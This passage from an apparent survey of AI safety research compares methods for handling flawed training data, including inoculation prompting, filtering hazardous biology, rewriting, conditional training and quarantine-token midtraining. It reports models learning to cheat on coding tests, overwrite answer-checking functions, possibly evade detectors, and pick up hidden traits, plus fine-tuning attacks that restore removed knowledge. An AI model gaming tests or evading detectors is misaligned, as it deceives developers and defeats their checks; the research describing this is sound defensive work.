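The researchers start with an inoculated model and collect 200 of its answers to ordinary prompts x, without a system prompt. They then put the inoculation prompt back, giving x′, and train the model for one pass to produce the same answers:

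$$\min_\theta \; -\log p_\theta\left(y_{\text{ordinary}} \mid x'\right)$$

Inoculation prompting trained the model to give a harmful answer to the prompt x′. Consistency training keeps that prompt but replaces the harmful answer with the model's own normal answer.

They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models that had been trained on dangerous sports advice. After inoculation, misalignment was near zero without the training prompt and between 28.9% and 40.4% with it. Consistency training brought misalignment with the prompt close to zero as well. Removing the misaligned answers from the 200 left about 126, and training on those worked just as well. Training on 200 ordinary instructions instead reduced misalignment only partly, so further training alone does not explain the full effect.

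The effect extended beyond the exact wording. After training on sports advice, no paraphrase or indirect reference to the trait produced more than 3% misaligned answers. Except for the prompt that most openly requested malice, every test prompt produced at most 4% after training on medical advice and at most 2% after training on financial advice. It is a problem if a model still somewhat obeys an explicit request for malice, but inoculation did not necessarily cause it.

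Consistency training copies whatever the model does by default. If plain inoculation has left some misalignment in that default behavior, or has suppressed a useful trait, consistency training could extend the problem to more prompts. Gautam and colleagues measured only misalignment in this experiment, not how well the models kept useful skills when the training prompt returned.

The same kind of training had mixed side effects when researchers used it to keep another model, Gemma-3-27B, calm after repeated rejection by a user. In a separate test, they gave the model facts about a notorious person. The calmer model's average alignment score was higher than the original's when the facts came before the question (62.5 against 52.6), but much lower when they came after it (48.0 against 77.8). The effect on how the model handles harmful requests is unclear, because the paper's main text reports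 a rise in successful attacks from 0.49 to 0.87, while its appendix reports the same numbers as a rise in refusals.

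## Inoculating, filtering or relabeling flawed training data

Inoculation prompting trains a model on the flawed data as is, and some of the bad behavior can stay dormant in the model. A developer who owns the data can instead delete the bad examples, rewrite them, or label them to distinguish them from the good ones. The strongest evidence for deletion comes from pretraining, the first and longest round of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of general text.

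### Deleting hazardous biology before training

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that has never read about a dangerous subject is hard to train on it later. They chose biology that could help someone build a biological weapon, and measured the model's knowledge of it with harmless stand-in questions.

Their filter has two stages. The first searches each document for words on a blocklist, such as "pathogen". About 92% of the pretraining documents contained too few of these words to need a closer look. In the second stage, a small classifier estimates whether each remaining document contains the unwanted knowledge. The classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training the language model.

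The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without filtering. The strictest version skipped the classifier and deleted every document that the blocklist flagged, about 8% of the pretraining documents and 9% of those in a shorter final phase. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On the hazardous questions, they did no better than chance when the researchers scored each answer separately, so that a model could not guess by comparing the options.

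The researchers then attacked the models by training them for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much harmful training as models with the best earlier protections. Training on harmless encyclopedia articles did not restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, an alternative method that scrambles a model's internal representations of harmful text.

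Filtering still only delays an attacker. The full attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and O'Brien, Casper and colleagues note that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They think suitable data may be harder to get than computing power, since the stand-in dataset and its tests cost over $200,000 to make. Rosati and colleagues' work on rearranging weights also suggests that an attacker can speed up a filtered model's relearning.

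Filtering training data can't keep information out of the prompt. When the researchers supplied a biology abstract containing the answer, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no defense they tested stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. A company that keeps its weights private could make use of this weakness by giving only trusted users access to a database of sensitive research.

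Filtering corresponds to hygiene, not vaccination. A model trained on filtered data resists relearning because an attacker has to teach it the subject from the beginning instead of reviving knowledge it already has.

The same team also tried a method a little closer to a vaccine, mixing deliberately false biology documents into the training data in the hope that wrong beliefs would interfere with correct ones. At best, this slightly slowed relearning, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

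### Facts are easier to filter than habits

Filtering seems to work less well against tendencies such as toxicity. *Deep Ignorance* reports that two other teams removed toxic and other harmful text from pretraining data, then gave their models ordinary safety training. Some of these models were easier to manipulate with hostile prompts than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues also tested versions of one of the filtered models and found that filtering did not consistently make it more resistant to harmful fine-tuning.

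They suggest this is because precise facts appear in only a small share of documents, so deleting those documents can keep a model from learning them. A model doesn't need precise knowledge to be rude or to comply with a harmful request. The other two teams had speculated that a model may need some familiarity with bad behavior to avoid it. This idea resembles McGuire's argument about people raised in a germ-free environment and would support the vaccine comparison if it held up, but so far it is a guess about why some filtered models did badly.

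Cheating on coding tests is also a tendency, so the biology results don't show that deleting cheating solutions would work as well.

### Bad habits from clean-looking examples

A filter can remove only what it can detect, and some traits pass through data that look clean. Subliminal learning is the extreme case. In Tan and colleagues' owl experiment, a filter that searched the lists of numbers for mentions of owls would have found none, but training on the lists still passed on the preference for owls.

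Researchers generally expect this effect when the model that wrote the data and the model trained on them share a base model. A developer can therefore reduce the risk by checking which model produced a dataset, and perhaps by using data from an unrelated model, even when inspecting the examples reveals nothing.

In the second case, the warning signs were visible, but the filter checked the wrong part of each example. The forum post *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* describes how Ariana Azarbal and colleagues made GPT-4o-mini cheat more by training it only on honest solutions. They did this in three steps.

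1. They gave the model coding problems with a few listed tests, one of which was wrong. A correct program would fail that test, so passing everything required a special case for the wrong answer. A system prompt urged the model to pass the tests even if it had to do this, and it cheated in 28% of its answers.
2. They sampled ten answers to each problem and kept only honest ones. A judge model looked for cheats, and the researchers removed two or three more that the judge had missed. This left 146 examples.
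3. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these examples without the system prompt that had encouraged cheating.

The model then cheated significantly more on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers left the original system prompt in the training data, the same honest answers made the model cheat less.

The likely cause is the reasoning before each answer. Half of these reasoning passages mentioned the tests, 32% stated an aim of passing them, and 20% noted that a test was wrong. In one example, the model considered building a workaround for the incorrect tests, then decided to write the correct logic first. Training on such an example makes the model more likely to write an honest program, but also more likely to think about cheating when nobody has asked it to.

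To check for subliminal learning, the researchers trained other OpenAI models on the same 146 examples. GPT-4o cheated more afterward, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated often to begin with, cheated less. But every model cheated more when trained without the encouraging prompt than with it, so subliminal learning can't fully explain the effect.

The researchers agreed with commenters that training on the programs without the reasoning would be an informative next test. They had confirmed the effect only on this task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they don't think it explains why leading models cheat today. But the result shows that a developer can label every outcome correctly and still make cheating worse.

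### Rewriting the bad examples

Deleting a flawed example also deletes whatever was useful in it. Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Data Refinement*, propose having a language model rewrite each example instead. For an original example x, the rewriting model g produces a new version y that meets some criterion h and differs from the original as little as possible:

$$y_i \sim g(\cdot \mid x_i), \qquad h(y_i) = 1, \qquad \Delta(x_i, y_i)\ \text{as small as possible}$$

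Here h is 1 if the text is acceptable, and Δ measures the distance between the two versions.

In one of their main tests, Jiang and colleagues used over 20,000 sentences containing 108 kinds of personal data, such as national identity numbers. Rewriting with Gemini Pro 1.5 removed 99% of the private strings, while a commercial detection service caught 53%. Gemini's precision was 80%, so roughly one in five of its changes replaced a harmless number. They also report that rewriting made very toxic conversation logs much less toxic, and that models could still learn useful information from the rewritten logs.

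In the worst case, rewriting a dataset takes about a third as much computation as training on it. Training runs each text forward through the model and then works backward to find the gradients, and the backward step takes about twice as much computation as the forward step. Rewriting needs roughly the forward step alone. The developer rewrites the dataset once and can then reuse it. Smaller rewriting models found nearly as many private strings but changed more harmless text.

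Replacing a cheating program with an honest one is harder than replacing a phone number in a conversation, because it requires solving the programming problem, while a phone number can be swapped without understanding the conversation. The rewriting model may also introduce its own traits into the data, and if it shares a base model with the model in training, subliminal learning could in principle transfer those traits.

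### Labeling good and bad text

A developer can also keep the flawed examples and mark them. In conditional pretraining, or conditional training, a scoring model rates each piece of text, and the language model learns to predict the text given its rating:

$$\max_\theta \sum_i \log p_\theta(x_i \mid c_i)$$

The label c might simply be "good" or "bad". When people use the model, the developer supplies the "good" label every time.

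Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) found in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* that conditional training, which labels pretraining text as good or bad, cut undesirable text by up to a factor of ten, even with prompts chosen to provoke it. The models kept their performance on other tasks. The method also worked much better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning on the same kind of feedback, where the model learns bad behavior and then has to unlearn it.

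Conditional training and inoculation prompting both attach an explanation to the bad data. An inoculated model then runs without the training instruction, so its behavior depends on how far the training changed its defaults, whereas a conditionally trained model runs with a label it saw on many good examples. Conditional training therefore seems safer, although a user who can change the label can also ask for the bad kind of text.

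*Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) compares conditional training with filtering and three other pretraining methods. Conditional training was the best overall for both capabilities and alignment, but filtering did better on HumanEval, a test of writing code, which matters for a developer with a flawed coding dataset. Rating the data took little compute compared with pretraining, and later work got good results against toxicity by labeling only part of the text.

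### Changing the prompt after the model has answered

Azarbal and colleagues' experiment is an example of recontextualization, in which a model writes its answers under one prompt and trains on them under another:

$$y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{\text{write}}), \qquad \text{then increase}\ \log p_\theta(y \mid x_{\text{train}})$$

The result depends on whether the prompt used to generate the responses is more or less permissive than the one used to train on them. Azarbal and colleagues generated responses with a prompt that encouraged cheating, then trained the model on them with a prompt that did not. The model learned to do some of what it had done under the first prompt even when it wasn't encouraged to.

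A developer who wants protection does the reverse, having the model write its answers under an ordinary prompt, or one that discourages cheating, and then training it on those answers under a prompt that permits cheating. The model should learn to behave well even when the prompt permits it not to. In reinforcement learning, this avoids the main danger of inoculation prompting, which is that a model given permission to cheat discovers more ways to do it.

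Gautam and colleagues' consistency training has the same structure but used a fixed set of answers. In reinforcement learning, a grader that rewards cheating would still reward any cheats the model wrote under the ordinary prompt, and the change of prompt would have to offset that reward.

### Confining bad behavior to a quarantine token

An inoculation prompt consists of ordinary words, so an ordinary prompt can accidentally resemble it. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to avoid this with a "quarantine token", a new token that meant nothing to the model until they taught it a meaning. Developers can also block the model from producing the token, so it can't put itself into the mode where misbehavior is allowed.

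The token was unfamiliar to the model, so the researchers first taught the model its meaning during midtraining, a stage between pretraining and the later training that turns a model into an assistant. They trained the model, Nemotron 3 Super, which has 120 billion parameters, on 300 million tokens of synthetic documents about AI systems that behave badly in quarantine mode, for research purposes, and normally everywhere else. They also trained it again on 300 million tokens of its earlier pretraining data.

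The researchers then trained the model on ordinary conversations and, finally, on 18,447 conversations containing dangerous financial, medical or sports advice. In this last stage, they told the model in the system prompt that it was in quarantine mode. They tested the model without the token on 280 new questions of the same kind (the in-distribution test) and on six broader tests of misalignment. The table gives the misalignment rates on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over five versions of the advice data.

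| Model and test prompt | In-distribution test | Broader tests |
|---|---|---|
| No midtraining on quarantine documents, ordinary prompt | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Inoculation midtraining, ordinary prompt | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Inoculation midtraining, "sandbox mode" | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Inoculation midtraining, "simulation mode" | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Inoculation midtraining, "quarantine mode" | 0.51 | 0.37 |

The model in the first row was trained on bad advice with the same quarantine system prompts but had not been given the documents that explained them, so the documents made a large difference. The model given the documents still learned harmless features of the data, such as answering in German or in Shakespearean prose.

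However, the new token did not prevent accidental triggers. Even without the token, test prompts containing the ordinary English word "quarantine" raised the in-distribution rate from 0.21 to 0.51, slightly above the rate without the special midtraining. None of the test prompts had this effect before the model was trained on bad advice. The method still produced conditional misalignment, which the researchers had partly designed it to prevent.

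Ordinary inoculation prompting, which the researchers tested with 64 paraphrases of one prompt, is far simpler than midtraining. It produced less dangerous advice than any version of midtraining and did about equally well on the broader tests. Midtraining's one advantage came when reinforcement learning rewarded only dangerous advice. The version with the widest range of documents worked in every run, while inoculation prompting failed in at least one. When the reward also covered following instructions, inoculation prompting did better.

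The method is also hard to tune. With 10 million tokens of quarantine documents it had little effect, and in a separate series of runs it worked best at 300 million. With 1.8 billion tokens, the in-distribution rate rose back to 0.38. The researchers suspect that with so many documents, the examples of bad behavior may outweigh the statements restricting it to quarantine mode. The same recipe did not work consistently on a 30-billion-parameter model, and on a 550-billion-parameter model it clearly reduced only the broader misalignment. Even documents in which quarantine mode made an AI talk about baking reduced misalignment somewhat, so part of the effect may come from simply having a separate mode.

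### Adding inoculation to alignment pretraining

Developers can use more than one of these strategies, but alignment pretraining could interfere with inoculation prompting. Alignment pretraining curates the pretraining data to give a model good tendencies from the start. If the model has therefore read little about malicious AI systems, a prompt asking it to be malicious may be less effective at eliciting that behavior.

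*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested inoculation prompting on two alignment-pretrained models and one ordinary model, each with 6.9 billion parameters. Without inoculation, all three had emergent misalignment rates between 6.6% and 7.3%. A strong inoculation prompt reduced the rates to between 0.2% and 0.3%. The two methods did not measurably interfere with each other, but the similar rates without inoculation suggest that alignment pretraining alone did almost nothing to prevent emergent misalignment.

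The researchers used three strengths of prompt and concluded that inoculation affected both kinds of model equally, to within 3 percentage points. The figures for the strong prompt are much closer than that. For the weaker prompts, 3 points is a wide margin relative to a starting rate of only about 7%, so a moderate difference could still exist. The inoculation prompts also did better than placebo prompts, and some of the protection remained when the researchers restored the prompt at test time, which a mismatch between training and test prompts alone can't explain.

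### A coding dataset in which a fifth of the solutions cheat

Suppose a developer has 10,000 coding problems, each with one solution, but 2,000 of the solutions only return the values that the visible tests expect. The developer wants a model that writes good code and doesn't cheat.

The visible tests can't identify the cheats because every cheat passes them. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) extends this point to reinforcement learning with automatic checks in general. Even with a complete record of training, a developer can't separate cheats from correct answers if the record's only information about correctness comes from the check. The developer needs another source of information, such as hidden tests, a human reviewer or a second model that reads the code.

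If this detector catches 90% of the cheats and wrongly flags 5% of the honest solutions, it flags 1,800 cheats and 400 honest solutions.

**Filtering** leaves 7,600 honest solutions and 200 cheats, so 2.6% of the remaining data are bad. If cheats are more common on difficult problems, the remaining problems will also be easier on average.

**Rewriting** keeps some of the difficult problems. If the rewriting model can solve 70% of the problems behind the 1,800 flagged cheats without cheating, the developer recovers 1,260 problems. Hidden tests are essential because the rewriting model may cheat too.

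**Conditional training** keeps all 10,000 solutions, labels 2,200 as cheating and the rest as honest, and then prompts the deployed model for honest code. The 200 cheating solutions it misses are labeled honest and make up 2.6% of the solutions with that label.

**Inoculation prompting** on the flagged solutions leaves the same 200 unflagged cheats under an ordinary prompt, but false alarms are less damaging. The developer could therefore use a more sensitive detector that catches 99% of the cheats and wrongly flags 30% of the honest solutions, which would leave only 20 cheats unflagged. Inoculation would keep the 2,400 honest solutions that filtering would then discard. In earlier tests, adding the instruction to clean examples usually did little harm.

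**Recontextualization** trains a model on its own answers, so the developer would use the 10,000 problems without their existing solutions. The model would write code under an ordinary prompt, and the developer would then train it on that code under a prompt that permits cheating.

**Inoculation midtraining** would require first training the model on a large set of documents about AI systems that cheat on tests only in quarantine mode, and then on the coding data. The method has a weakness involving the word "sandbox", which is a problem here because programming assistants often run their code in environments with that name.

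| Strategy | What the developer needs to know | Extra cost | Useful data lost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Which solutions cheat | A detector | All flagged solutions, including honest ones | Missed cheats; bad habits in the reasoning; subliminal traits |
| Rewriting | Which solutions cheat and how to check a correct one | A rewriting model and hidden tests | Problems the rewriting model can't solve | The rewriting model adds its own mistakes or cheats |
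| Conditional training | Which solutions cheat | A detector, and a label in every later prompt | Little | Missed cheats carry the good label; users may request the bad one |
| Inoculation prompting | What the flaw is, and preferably which solutions have it | Very little | Little, unless the flaw and the skill are closely linked | Cheating returns under prompts that resemble the training |
| Recontextualization | What the flaw is | New answers from the model | The existing solutions | The wrong order of prompts spreads the flaw; the grader may still reward cheats |
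| Inoculation midtraining | What kind of flaw to expect | Hundreds of millions of tokens of documents and another training stage | Some harmless traits carry over less | Related words bring the behavior back; results vary with model size and amount of data |

Keeping the cheating examples is worthwhile only if a model can learn something useful from them. A program that cheats by returning the expected values contains little good code, so inoculation has less to preserve here than in a dataset of persuasive but toxic replies. Wichers and colleagues found that a base model improved after inoculated training on cheating examples alone, but a model that could already follow instructions gained little.

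### Direct comparisons

None of these studies tests filtering, rewriting, labeling and inoculation on the same flawed dataset. *Steering RL Training* comes closest, comparing filtering, penalties and inoculation prompting in reinforcement learning. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole that let the model replace the function that checks its answers. Before training, the model exploited or tried to exploit the loophole in 0.09% of its answers. After ordinary training, it successfully exploited the loophole in 79%.

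With a perfect detector, removing every cheat from the training updates reduced this to 0.9%, and penalizing cheats reduced it to about zero. To the researchers' surprise, both methods also produced models that programmed slightly better than those trained without the loophole. Filtering may have left some cheating because the model still learned from correct answers that included an unnecessary replacement for the checking function. Like the honest solutions in Azarbal and colleagues' experiment, these examples had the right outcome but still contained part of the bad habit.

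Imperfect detectors made the results less reliable. When the detector was a small language model that was right only about half the time during training, filtering failed in two of three runs. Filtering out too many honest answers leaves fewer examples in each batch, so the remaining cheats have more influence. Penalties prevented cheating more reliably than filtering, but they reduced coding ability slightly more at the same level of accuracy. In some runs, the model may also have learned to evade the detector, for example by writing longer answers.

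Inoculation prompting gave only modest protection. In some runs the model ended up cheating little, while in others it learned to cheat almost completely, and the most protective prompt also reduced coding performance the most. Anthropic measured whether cheating led to wider misalignment, which this study did not test, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other. The comparison covers only one small model, with three runs per method.

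For the coding dataset, this evidence favors removing or rewriting the cheats if the developer has good hidden tests. Inoculation is more useful for solutions that the tests can't classify, because inoculating an honest solution by mistake does little harm. It is also more useful as protection against wider misalignment from cheats that remain in the data.
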